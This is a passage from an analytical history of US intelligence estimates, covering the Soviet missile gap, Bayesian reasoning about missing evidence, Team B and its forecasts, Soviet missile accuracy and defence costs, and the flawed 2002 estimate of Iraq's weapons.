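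Roger Hilsman, head of intelligence at the State Department, objected in a dissent of June 1961 that the estimate gave only probable numbers, so policymakers could not tell whether they could safely rule out a much larger Soviet force. He wanted the agencies to also state the largest force that the evidence allowed. He put that maximum at 200 launchers for mid-1961, but said 200 was definitely less likely than 100. His numbers were much too high, but stating both a probable number and a maximum would have given planners more information than a single range.

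### The split of August 1960

After the Senate hearing went badly for him, Dulles ordered a complete re-examination of the evidence. Working groups from several agencies reviewed about 95 suspected missile sites. By April 1960 they had confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and had classed none of the others as probable and four as possible. The Air Force had kept a long list of suspected sites to itself, and the chairman of the committee in charge, an Air Force colonel, had to demand it in writing from his own service.

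The agencies still disagreed after the review, which had found very little. NIE 11-8-60, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, dated 1 August 1960, had 36 dissenting footnotes and no agreed forecast. It described three illustrative Soviet programmes, A, B and C, and each agency said which it found most likely.

CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (May 1961) list earlier forecasts of how many missiles the Soviets would have on launchers. For mid-1961, the CIA had expected 150, the Army and Navy 50, and the Air Force 200. For mid-1963, the figures were 400, 200 and 700.

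These numbers agree fairly well with the estimate. Its published text omits the chart of the three programmes, but an editors' note confirms all three totals for mid-1963. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reproduce the chart and read it as about 50 for the Army and Navy in mid-1961 and about 200 for the Air Force, with the CIA in between. Only the briefing notes give the CIA's figure as exactly 150. The notes also oversimplify the dispute, because the State Department, the Joint Staff and another Pentagon office took positions between those of the CIA and the Air Force.

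All these were estimates of what the Soviet Union would probably build, and the agencies wrote that they had too little direct evidence to establish the scale or pace of the programme. They described their figures for later years as "highly tentative". They also reported that their calculations of how many missiles the Soviet Union needed to attack SAC varied too much with the assumptions to be a reliable basis for estimating its goals. Six months earlier, the same kind of calculation had helped produce the range of 140–200, which still included the CIA's new figure of 150.

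In a footnote, the Army's intelligence chief objected to the word "insufficient". He argued that much of the direct evidence was negative, since searches for sites, troop training and production beyond the needs of testing had found none. Setting that evidence aside, he wrote, led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

### What the agencies could see

Test firings showed American intelligence agencies the range, reliability and approximate size of the missile they called the SS-6, but almost nothing about how many Moscow had ordered. The missile was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas, burned fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long, and needed a railway line to every launch site. Its continued testing, which Parkinson and Potter call the strongest evidence available in 1959, led the agencies to assume that Moscow would deploy it widely. However, the Soviet space programme used the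 same rocket, so continued testing did not necessarily mean deployment. Dulles's staff had asked the Hyland panel about this possibility.

The U-2, a high-flying reconnaissance aircraft, photographed Tyuratam in August 1957. President Eisenhower later stopped flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months because he was worried by Soviet protests and hoped for arms control. Large areas remained unseen. On 1 May 1960 a U-2 set out to photograph sites including suspected missile complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya in the north. Soviet defences shot it down, and the overflights ended. When the agencies wrote NIE 11-8-60 three months later, they had no prospect of better pictures.

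In August 1960 a Corona satellite returned its first film. Bird and Bird report that this one mission yielded more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. Resolution was poor at first. A December mission took the first satellite pictures of an ICBM site, at Plesetsk, but analysts could not yet be sure what the pictures showed.

In October 1960, a new, smaller Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam, killing or injuring hundreds of people. Moscow announced that the commander of its rocket forces had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed unusual flights into the test range and slowly worked out what had happened. Further tests in early 1961 suggested that the Soviet Union was preparing to replace the SS-6.

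In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, first met British and American officers. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge ICBM force when he had practically none. He also warned that the Soviet economy would eventually produce such a force.

All of this was available in some form when the agencies wrote NIE 11-8-61 in June. A footnote in CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) closely matches Penkovsky's report that talk of "hundreds" of ICBMs was idle, but the main text put the current force at 50–100 launchers in 10 to 15 complexes. The agencies said they based this figure on their sense of the programme's tempo and their judgment of how much their coverage had probably missed. They had not positively identified any launch site outside the test range.

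### The revision of September 1961

Satellite photographs from June and July changed the estimate within weeks. On 21 September the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" in NIE 11-8/1-61, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (CIA, 1961). They now put current Soviet strength at 10–25 launchers that could fire at the United States.

The estimators explained both ends of the range, which they had rarely done before. The low figure, 10 launchers, allowed for a token force at Tyuratam and perhaps Plesetsk. The high figure, 25, allowed for a few more complexes that were operational but undetected. They now believed the force was small because Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome SS-6 missiles and press on with the SS-6's successor. If they were right, US estimators had spent two years forecasting a larger deployment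 that Soviet leaders had already decided against.

The agencies forecast 75–125 launchers for mid-1963, based on assumptions that a critic could dispute separately. For the high figure, they assumed that eight complexes of eight launchers were under construction and that work on four more would start by the end of the year. These twelve complexes would add 96 launchers to an existing 25, making 121. For the low figure, they assumed that six complexes were under construction and two more would follow. If these were also the same size, they would add 64 launchers to an existing ten, making 74.

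The table compares the estimates with the actual numbers that Parkinson and Potter give. These actual numbers come from later American analysis of the whole Soviet programme, not from Soviet records.

| Estimate | About mid-1961 | Mid-1963 | What the figures describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIE 11-10-57, December 1957 | 500 | none | Possible force |
| NIE 11-5-58, 1958 | 500, in 1961 or 1962 | none | Possible force |
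| NIE 11-8-59, February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | Probable force |
| NIE 11-8-60, August 1960 | 50, 150 or 200 | 200, 400 or 700 | Probable force, by agency |
| NIE 11-8-61, June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | Probable force |
| NIE 11-8/1-61, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 | Probable force |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 91 | |

Even the September figure for current strength was too high, by a factor of at least two and a half. But the forecast range for 1963 was the first agreed range for that year to contain the true number. The Air Force dissented again, estimating that the Soviets had had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 two years later. Later in the 1960s, the estimates were too low.

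The agencies lowered some estimates after seeing the new photographs, but kept their estimate of medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, at 250–300 launchers. They wrote that they now made this estimate "with greater assurance".

### What an empty photograph proves

Between 1959 and early 1961 the agencies kept searching for missile sites and found nothing definite. How far this should have lowered their estimates depends on how much of the country they had seen and where the sites could have been. A simplified example with invented numbers shows this.

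Suppose the Soviet Union has either a large programme of ten launch complexes or a small one with a single complex. Before seeing any photographs, analysts put the chance of the large programme at 80 percent. They then photograph a tenth of the areas where complexes could be and find none. Assume for now that they always recognise a complex in a photograph, and that each complex is equally likely to be anywhere in the possible areas, regardless of where the others are.

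If the programme is small, the chance of finding nothing is 90 percent. If it is large, all ten complexes must lie outside the photographed tenth, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Bayes's rule weighs each explanation by how well it predicted the result, so the revised chance of a large programme is

(0.80 × 0.35) / (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.61.

Finding nothing has lowered the chance from 80 to 61 percent. An analyst who still expects a large programme is being reasonable.

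Now suppose the photographs cover half of the areas and still show nothing. The chance of missing a single complex is 50 percent, but the chance of missing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The chance of a large programme falls below 1 percent.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the complexes are scattered independently of the areas photographed. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the Soviets have managed to put every complex, whether there is one or ten, outside those areas. With half of the areas photographed, the chance of finding nothing is then about 20 percent for the large programme and 60 percent for the small one. The revised chance of a large programme is 57 percent, so even a modest suspicion of systematic concealment removes nearly all of the photographs' value as evidence against it.

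In June 1961 the Army and Navy held that the near absence of evidence of Soviet missile deployment strengthened the case that little had occurred, because launch sites were such large undertakings that intelligence would have detected any substantial programme. The Air Force replied that Soviet security was so tight, and coverage so patchy, that intelligence could not expect to identify more than a small part of the force. In the agreed text, the majority wrote that the lack of confirmation might be due to limited coverage and Soviet secrecy, or to a small deployment, and that they could not be sure which.

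Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile analysis, calculated from American experience that building a force of 500 missiles by the projected dates would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Gaps in U-2 coverage could explain why nobody had photographed a launch site, but not so easily why other sources had picked up no sign of such an effort. In Stoertz's paper, the estimators concluded that absence of firm evidence "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment". The missing evidence indeed did not prove that no missiles had been deployed, but giving it no weight at all would be a mistake, and the CIA's figure for mid-1961 barely changed after the search of early 1960 found nothing.

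The Air Force treated Soviet secrecy as evidence of a big missile programme, arguing that it showed how much importance Moscow attached to its missiles. But a bluffing government would have been just as secretive, so the secrecy should not have made a big programme seem more likely. The Air Force also wrote that if some of its suspected missile sites proved false, others would undoubtedly turn up to replace them. By that reasoning, only a search of the whole country could have counted against its estimate.

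By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected before. It had also become hard to believe that the Soviets were concealing most of their ICBMs, because analysts had found so many medium-range missile sites. They had identified about 50 fixed sites in the western Soviet Union, with some 200 launch pads, although they had previously believed that these missiles were deployed in mobile units. They also knew that launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test ranges.

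### Agency interest and honest inference

The simplest explanation of the overestimates is that the Air Force wanted to buy its own bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet missile force was the best argument for them. Bird and Bird write that the worst exaggerations came from the service likely to benefit from them. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for the same budget, consistently gave low estimates. Forecasts of Soviet heavy bombers differed in the same way. In February 1960, the Air Force forecast 200 for mid-1963 and the Army forecast 75.

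The changes in the estimates are also suspicious. Between February and August 1960, the agencies completed a thorough search and identified no operational launch sites. The Army and Navy cut their figure for mid-1961 from 140 to 50, while the Air Force raised its own from 185 to 200. The failure to find sites may have been weak evidence, but it could not be a reason to expect more of them.

Institutional interests do not explain the size of the error. The CIA had no missiles to buy, yet it estimated that the Soviets would have 150 in mid-1961, when they actually had four. The State Department had none to buy either, and its estimates were usually higher than the CIA's. Even the Army and Navy, which had an interest in low estimates, were more than ten times too high in August 1960. All of these agencies believed that Moscow would deploy the SS-6 in large numbers, and none had the evidence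 to test that belief. Khrushchev's boasts, Sputnik and the fear of a surprise attack on SAC also pushed their estimates up.

Honest inference from missing data therefore explains most of the overestimate, and the agencies' interests explain much of the disagreement among their estimates. The two are hard to separate inside any one agency. Air Force officers may well have sincerely believed that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, and that belief would have made a hidden force easier to accept. The Army had an interest in a low number, but that did not weaken its argument about negative evidence. By June 1961 the Army and Navy estimated "a few" operational launchers, which was right.

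### The CIA's defence

Stoertz prepared his paper in 1968 for possible use by the CIA's director with the incoming administration. He conceded that the estimates had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects, but maintained that they had contributed to the missile-gap crisis without causing it. He attributed the crisis to the effect of the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight on analysts, politicians and the public, and to public comparisons between estimated Soviet forces and planned American ones. Intelligence agencies had not made such comparisons or published their estimates.

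Much of this is fair. Air Force generals and opposition senators, including John Kennedy, argued publicly that the United States was falling behind, and Sputnik would have alarmed Americans whatever the agencies wrote. The comparison also depended on American strength, which politicians judged pessimistically because of publicised launch failures. But the United States deployed its first ICBM unit in 1959 and was ahead by 1961 at the latest.

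The claim that the estimates were secret is weaker, because cabinet members and the CIA's director cited their conclusions to Congress, and newspapers obtained the figures. Four days after NIE 11-8/1-61, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the missile gap, reported that the maximum estimate of Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to well under 50. Analysts whose figures become public this way have to expect readers who never see the footnotes. Stoertz himself acknowledged that both defenders and critics of the administration had used the estimates in public.

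He enclosed with his paper a briefing note that Kent had dictated in February 1961 to prepare the CIA's director for Congress. Kent wrote that the agencies had reasonably firm evidence about the missile's range and performance. Their evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that they would have preferred to give no numbers, and they gave them only because the threat was too important to leave out. He added that nobody should be surprised that the agencies disagreed. Kent's warning was clearer than the one Dulles had given Congress a year earlier, but it remained an unpublished draft.

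## Soviet strategic forces after 1961 and the Team B review

After 1961, American analysts could generally count the Soviet Union's long-range missiles. Satellites photographed the country regularly, and a missile silo took about a year and a half to build, so analysts usually saw one long before it was ready. This let them forecast the size of the force quite accurately for the next year or so. Forecasts for later years had to include silos the Soviets had not started building, and analysts now predicted far too few missiles, after predicting far too many during the missile gap.

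In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff compares the forecasts in the National Intelligence Estimates with later counts. In October 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400–700 ICBM launchers in mid-1970, and even the Air Force expected only 600–900. The actual number was 1,371. In 1965 the agencies forecast 500–1,000 for mid-1975, but the actual number was 1,601, even though a 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had stopped the Soviet Union and the United States from starting new launchers.

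The agencies had assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and a few hundred in protected silos would be enough for that. In 1964 they wrote that they did not believe Moscow aimed to match the American force. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also said it wanted deterrence, yet it was deploying more than 1,000 ICBMs.

U.S. intelligence analysts also misjudged Soviet priorities in Europe. In September 1961 they expected the number of medium-range missile launchers to level off at 350–450, but it reached 709. American planners thought of these weapons as "peripheral", but Soviet planners did not, because NATO's nuclear forces were close to their border.

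### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

In the early 1970s many critics of the Pentagon still believed that it always exaggerated Soviet forces and that this drove the arms race. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested the first claim in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He collected every long-range prediction of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the Secretary of Defense's annual reports to Congress between 1962 and 1972, and found 51 that he could check against actual deployments by mid-1972. He left out short-range predictions that mostly covered launchers already under construction.

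He used the Secretary's figures instead of the intelligence estimates because they were precise and because the Secretary used them to justify American weapons. The Secretary had also said that the top of his range exceeded the highest figure in the national estimates, so the test should have favoured the critics.

| | ICBMs | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
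| Predictions | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| High figure reached the actual number | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle of range ÷ actual number, on average | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| High figure ÷ actual number, on average | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The actual Soviet force exceeded the high figure in 42 of the 51 cases. If each high figure had been set to leave a one-in-ten chance of a larger force, this should have happened about five times. The 51 predictions are not independent, since a Secretary who misjudged Soviet plans one year would probably repeat the mistake the next, but they were still mostly too low.

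The ratios in the table also make the forecasts look better than they were, because much of each predicted force already existed or was visibly under construction. Wohlstetter therefore compared the predicted additions with the actual ones. The Soviet Union added three times as many ICBMs as the middle of the predicted range, and about twice as many submarine missiles. By contrast, estimates of when launchers already under construction would be finished were only 3 percent too low for ICBMs and 2 percent too high for submarine missiles.

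Wohlstetter thought that officials had assumed the Soviets shared an American theory of deterrence, and that embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed them from overestimating Soviet forces to underestimating them. Whenever Soviet construction paused, perhaps for bad weather or a change of missile type, people in Washington said that the programme was levelling off. He found no sign that forecasters learned from their errors.

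The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* recounts the long debate that the article set off. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, replied in 1975 that the two countries were copying each other like apes on a treadmill and that the United States should try restraint. His argument could hold whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, accepted that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but thought it reasonable that the public believed in one, since each country watched the other's weapons programmes almost desperately.

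The choice of years is a bigger limitation, because Wohlstetter's test begins just after the missile gap and ends just before the errors changed direction again. He thought officials sometimes estimated too high, sometimes too low, and sometimes correctly, and he did not claim a permanent bias.

### Team B's case

The low forecasts of the 1960s gave critics of détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow, a strong argument against the agencies. Members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, proposed that a second group examine the same secret data as the official analysts and write a competing estimate. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

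There were three such groups, and two of them dealt with missile accuracy and air defence. "Team B" usually means the third, on Soviet objectives, which was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. The other full members were William Van Cleave, Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation, and two retired generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt. Its advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. The team had at most twelve weeks. Its report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that the members were selected because they took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task was to find out whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested.

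Team B began with how the agencies collected evidence. The Soviet Union was so closed that most reliable information came from satellites and listening stations, which reveal weapons better than motives. Team B argued that analysts therefore concentrated on what the Soviets were building and neglected why, although nobody can interpret a count of silos without some idea of what the silos are for. Analysts who did not examine Soviet aims directly would assume that the Soviets had the aims Americans would have in the same position. Team B called this "mirror-imaging" and considered it the main cause of the agencies' mistakes.

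The argument is good up to this point. It explains the forecasts of the 1960s and applies to any estimate in which the hardware is easy to see but the decisions are not.

Team B then based its own account of Soviet aims on Russian history, military doctrine and Soviet leaders' statements. It concluded that Moscow sought superiority in every kind of force and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. It thought the threat might peak as early as 1980–1983.

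The evidence for these conclusions was much weaker, partly because Team B read it in a way that left little room for contrary evidence. Team B took Soviet leaders at their word when they spoke aggressively to their own people, but assumed they were trying to influence foreign opinion when they told Westerners something milder. It agreed that they had usually behaved cautiously, but attributed this to temporary military weakness. Their caution was therefore compatible with the theory, which bolder behavior would have supported. Team B improved on the agencies by stating an assumption they had left unstated, but it held its own assumption more firmly than the evidence allowed.

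The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* approved of outside review. The committee thought some of Team B's criticisms were valid, especially on technical questions, but objected that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. The panel had also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although the advisory board and the CIA's director had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. Readers therefore got few competing figures that they could later check.

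### What later evidence showed

The Team B forecasts that could be checked were mostly too high. According to Garthoff, Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It expected a mobile system for shooting down missiles, but none appeared. It criticised the agencies for predicting that the SS-16, a mobile ICBM, would remain a small programme, and the Soviets deployed none. It also warned that the Soviets could quickly turn the shorter-range SS-20 into an ICBM by adding a third stage, which they could perhaps have done but didn't.

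Team B saw no sign that economic needs were restraining Soviet strategic forces and did not expect them to do so soon. In fact, Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending, and they kept it slow for nine years.

Evidence about Soviet aims is harder to interpret. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) uses the papers of a Soviet official, Vitalii Kataev, to reconstruct the missile programme of the 1970s. Podvig describes an internal dispute, so bitter that it became known as the "small civil war", over whether to keep vulnerable missiles that were useful only if fired first or pay for hardened silos that would let missiles survive an attack. The Soviet Union chose the silos. Senior officers also said after the Cold War that they had not sought the ability to strike first. The documents support them, though officers have reasons to say this whether or not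 it is true. Garthoff, a former CIA estimator and a severe critic of Team B, concedes that nobody can fully settle what Soviet leaders believed.

Team B's weakest reasoning was about anti-submarine warfare. American missile submarines were the part of the nuclear force most likely to survive a surprise attack, because they were hard to find. Navies mainly tracked submarines by sound, and the worry was that Soviet scientists would find another way. The agencies had no evidence of such a system and thought one unlikely for years to come, but Garthoff reports that Team B found the lack of evidence ominous.

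Finding nothing should lower the chance that a secret programme exists, as with the missing missile sites of 1960, or leave it unchanged if the programme was certain to escape notice. It can raise the chance only if silence is more likely with a programme than without one, as when scientists who used to publish on a subject suddenly stop. Team B's narrower complaint, that the agencies were unusually definite about the long-term future of a technology, was better founded, because the absence of a system in 1976 was limited evidence about whether one would exist in 1986.

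### The range of the Backfire

The Backfire, or Tu-22M, was a new Soviet bomber. If it could attack the United States, there was a case for counting it under the SALT limits on long-range weapons, but Moscow insisted that it was a medium bomber and should not count. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) called it one of the most vexing issues in the negotiations.

A bomber's range depends on how the crew flies it. Suppose an aircraft can fly 8,000 km at its most economical height and speed, and its target is 6,000 km away.

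- If it has to return home, it needs to fly 12,000 km and cannot reach the target.
- If it can fly on and land in a friendly country, it reaches the target with enough fuel for another 2,000 km.
- If it flies the last 1,500 km close to the ground to avoid radar, and burns fuel twice as fast there, it uses the equivalent of 7,500 km. It reaches the target, but with fuel for only another 500 km.
- If it takes on fuel for 3,000 km more from a tanker on the way, it can make the same low approach and still fly 3,500 km afterwards.

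Whether the Soviet Backfire bomber could attack the United States depended on its flight plan. Air Force intelligence stressed that the aircraft had some intercontinental capability and that the Soviets could increase it. The CIA argued that it was best suited to targets in Europe and Asia and that the Soviets would use it there. Team B wrote that it "clearly possesses intercontinental capability". Garthoff says that Team B considerably overestimated the range, but a correct figure would not have ended the dispute, because part of the disagreement was that the Air Force was describing what the aircraft could do while the CIA was predicting how the Soviets would use it.

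Where the Soviets based the aircraft and how they trained its crews supported the CIA's view of how they would use it. An estimate could have given negotiators the aircraft's range for each flight plan and, separately, the likelihood that the Soviets would prepare for that plan. Knowing both, negotiators might still have wanted limits on an aircraft that could attack the United States only on a one-way flight.

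### The accuracy of the SS-19

The SS-19 was an ICBM with six warheads that could each strike a separate target. Whether it threatened American missiles depended on its accuracy. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aiming point within which half the warheads land.

Podvig compares American estimates with Soviet records:

| Version of the SS-19 | American estimate of CEP | Soviet records |
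|---|---|---|
| First version, in service from 1975 | about 470 m, later about 400 m | 650 m |
| Improved version, in service from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

In 1974 the agencies estimated the accuracy of the first generation of Soviet multiple-warhead missiles at about 470 m. Team B's accuracy panel challenged this figure as too complacent, and after 1976 the estimates generally assumed about 400 m. The 1974 figure had already overstated the SS-19's accuracy, and the revision increased the error.

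The larger mistake came after October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its missiles. American analysts had predicted that the next generation, due in the early 1980s, might achieve a CEP of 280 m. Podvig believes they mistook the modified missiles for an early arrival of that generation. Garthoff attributes the new figures to test results that looked better than expected, and denies that Team B influenced them. The two accounts are compatible, since analysts who expect a more accurate missile may see evidence of one in ambiguous test data. The Soviet Union did not deploy missiles with a CEP of 220 m until 1988.

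A difference of 140 m matters a great deal against a hardened silo. If misses scatter evenly around the aiming point, the chance that a warhead lands within a distance R of the silo is

1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

Suppose that a warhead has to land within 260 m of a silo to destroy it. This distance roughly reproduces a 1981 estimate that two warheads would destroy a silo 75 to 80 percent of the time. With a CEP of 250 m, in the middle of the American range, one warhead has a 53 percent chance of destroying the silo and two have a 78 percent chance. With a CEP of 390 m, in the middle of the Soviet figures, the chances are 27 and 46 percent. If two warheads were aimed at each of the 1,000 silos of the Minuteman, the main American ICBM, about 220 missiles would survive in the first case and 540 in the second.

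Such calculations produced the "window of vulnerability", the fear that the Soviet Union could soon destroy most American ICBMs in a surprise attack, which helped justify new American missiles. The agencies lowered their estimates of Soviet accuracy in the early 1980s, and in their estimate for 1984–85 they moved the projected date of the danger ten years later, to the early 1990s. Podvig calculates that Soviet forces barely reached this capability in 1991. Even then, American submarines and bombers could have retaliated, as the agencies had noted since 1973.

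### What the forces cost

The published Soviet defence budget was useless as a guide to actual spending, so the CIA estimated the cost from the forces themselves. In its "building-block" method, analysts first counted everything they could, including soldiers, tanks, ships, missiles and bases. They then worked out what each item would cost in the United States, which gave a dollar total to compare with American spending. To find the burden on the Soviet economy, they converted the costs into roubles, using Soviet prices where they knew them and, where they did not, an estimated exchange ratio for each type of goods, and divided the rouble total by Soviet national output.

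Building 1,000 tanks in America at $500,000 each would cost $500 million. At 0.4 roubles to the dollar, the same tanks would cost 200 million roubles. If better information shows that Soviet factories need 0.8 roubles to produce a dollar's worth of tank, the estimated cost doubles to 400 million roubles, even though the number of tanks hasn't changed.

In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the Soviet defence burden from 6–8 percent of national output to 11–13 percent, mainly because it had new evidence on Soviet prices. Its estimate of Soviet forces hardly changed. The CIA had learned that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than it had thought.

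A reader who saw only the two percentages could easily conclude that the agencies had missed half the Soviet army. Team B argued that low estimates of the burden had contributed to underestimates of weapons programmes. But analysts counted the weapons first and calculated the cost from that count, so Team B's argument reversed the method. The new figure was still evidence of Soviet intentions, since a government that spends an eighth of its output on defence must give its forces high priority. It also meant that each further missile cost the economy more than analysts had believed, which was a reason to expect slower growth.

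In 1982 CIA analysts found that Soviet defence spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year after 1976, not the 4–5 percent the agency had estimated, and that spending on new weapons had been almost flat. Officials who had cited the higher rate to support American rearmament stopped mentioning it. The size of the defence burden on the Soviet economy remains uncertain, because Soviet prices were so arbitrary that even the leadership did not know what its forces cost.

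### Several futures instead of one

The agencies could have handled some of these uncertainties by describing more than one future force, as they had in August 1960. They did so again in 1970, when they gave three possible ICBM forces, ranging from 1,350 to 2,100 launchers. Garthoff thinks this range is too broad to be of much use. That seems a little harsh, since the size of the force depended on an arms agreement that the two governments were still negotiating, and photography could not have revealed the outcome. The actual force of 1,601 launchers fell inside the range, whereas the single ranges given for most of the previous decade had been too low.

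Projecting alternative forces worked less well later in the decade. The actual number of warheads fell within the estimated range every year from 1970 to 1977, but from 1978 to 1985 even the low end was too high. The agencies gave one projection in which Moscow kept to the SALT limits, one without limits, and one in which it suddenly broke out of them. They presented all three as equally valid, so the highest made a strong impression. Podvig cites projections of up to 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, while his table of deployed missiles adds up to roughly 6,000 warheads for 1985.

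The projections differed over the treaty but shared the assumption that Moscow would buy most of the weapons it was developing. In 1982 CIA analysts noticed that the forecast for each weapon looked reasonable, but that together the forecasts implied an implausible increase in spending. If ten programmes each have a 60 percent chance of going ahead on schedule, each one is likely to do so. But the chance that all ten will is only 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent, if they are independent, and a limited budget makes it lower still. Team B had complained that viewing each programme in isolation hid the scale of the Soviet build-up, but by the 1980s the same practice was causing estimates to exaggerate it.

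The analysts did not know which programmes Moscow would cut. By 1986 they had a method that simulated thousands of combinations of cuts, which would have given a realistic total without requiring them to pick one. The CIA's head of Soviet analysis proposed explaining the problem in a footnote to that year's estimate, but the footnote was not accepted.

Alternative force projections would have been most useful at the end of the 1980s. In early December 1988 the agencies wrote that they had seen no convincing evidence of basic change in Soviet military policy under Mikhail Gorbachev. Less than a week later, Gorbachev announced that he would cut 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. CIA analysts had written in June that there was a good chance of unilateral cuts by the end of the decade, but the national estimate included no projection with such cuts. As late as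 August 1991, the agencies projected strong and modern Soviet strategic forces for the next ten years "barring a collapse of central authority or the economy". Garthoff does not blame them for missing the collapse, but asks why they did not add a second projection when they had already named the condition under which the first would fail.

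## The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In November 1990 American analysts thought that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, because they had detected no coordinated programme. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had run a large programme, which had been much closer to success than almost anyone had expected. They had also underestimated Iraq's biological weapons. For the next decade they worried about being fooled again, and in October 2002 they overestimated Iraq's weapons.

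The National Intelligence Estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* appeared in October 2002, almost four years after United Nations inspectors had left Iraq and five months before the American invasion. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) searched the country after the invasion until September 2004. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the ISG's head still allowed for a small possibility that some weapons remained. A presidential inquiry, the WMD Commission, used the ISG's findings to check the estimate line by line. The Arms Control Association reported that the commission told the President the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments".

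| Subject | Judgment in October 2002 | Stated confidence | What the ISG found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Iraq "probably" had at least 100 tonnes of agent and "possibly" 500, and had restarted production | High that it had weapons; no rating for the tonnage | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, mobile production plants and a larger programme than before the Gulf War | High | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991–92 and had no mobile plants |
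| Nuclear | Most agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007–2009 | Moderate | Iraq had not tried to rebuild it after 1991 |
| Drones | Iraq was developing one "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent" | No separate rating | The drones were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |

The agencies were right that Iraq had missiles with ranges beyond the 150 km the United Nations allowed. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) suggests that this was easier to judge because sensors outside the country could measure a missile's range, whereas the other judgments depended on what Iraq's leaders intended.

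The confidence ratings were not much help to a careful reader. One rating, of moderate confidence, covered both the claim that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon and the claim that it was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009, although the evidence for the two was quite different. Another rating, of high confidence, applied to the statement that the agencies were "not detecting portions of these weapons programs", which assumed that the programmes existed.

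### A hundred tonnes, or five hundred

Early in 2002 the agencies believed that Iraq had 10 to 100 tonnes of chemical agent, and perhaps the ingredients for another 200 tonnes. They had estimated these amounts in 1999 from the weapons and chemicals that Iraq could not account for, assuming that it still had some of them.

The lowest figure in the October estimate was the highest in the previous one. For the upper figure of 500 tonnes of chemical agent, analysts considered how much Iraq had held before the Gulf War and how much it could deliver with its remaining weapons. The WMD Commission found that both figures rested largely on what Iraq could have made with its factories and the ingredients that were unaccounted for. Readers might therefore mistake an estimate of production capacity for one of existing stocks, as with the 1957 figure of 500 Soviet missiles.

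The wording made the range hard to use. "Probably" at least 100 tonnes leaves some chance of less, but it does not show whether "less" means 90 tonnes or none. "Possibly" 500 gives no odds. The agencies began the same sentence by admitting that they had "little specific information" on the stockpile, and in November they wrote that they had almost none on its size, composition or location. Yet in another estimate in January 2003, they dropped "probably" and "possibly" and wrote that Iraq had "100 to 500 metric tons of weaponized bulk agent".

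### Layering

Through 2001 the agencies had seen no evidence of large-scale chemical production. They changed their minds mainly because of satellite photographs of lorries. From March 2002 analysts noticed a distinctive tanker, the Samarra type, at ammunition depots and other suspect sites. Iraq had used such tankers when it moved chemical weapons in the 1980s. The analysts reasoned as follows:

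1. The tankers meant that Iraq was moving chemical weapons.
2. There were so many shipments that the army must already have the weapons.
3. For the army to have them, Iraq must have added to its stock within the past year.
4. To add to its stock, Iraq must have restarted production.

The commission calls this "layering", which means building one judgment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of each.

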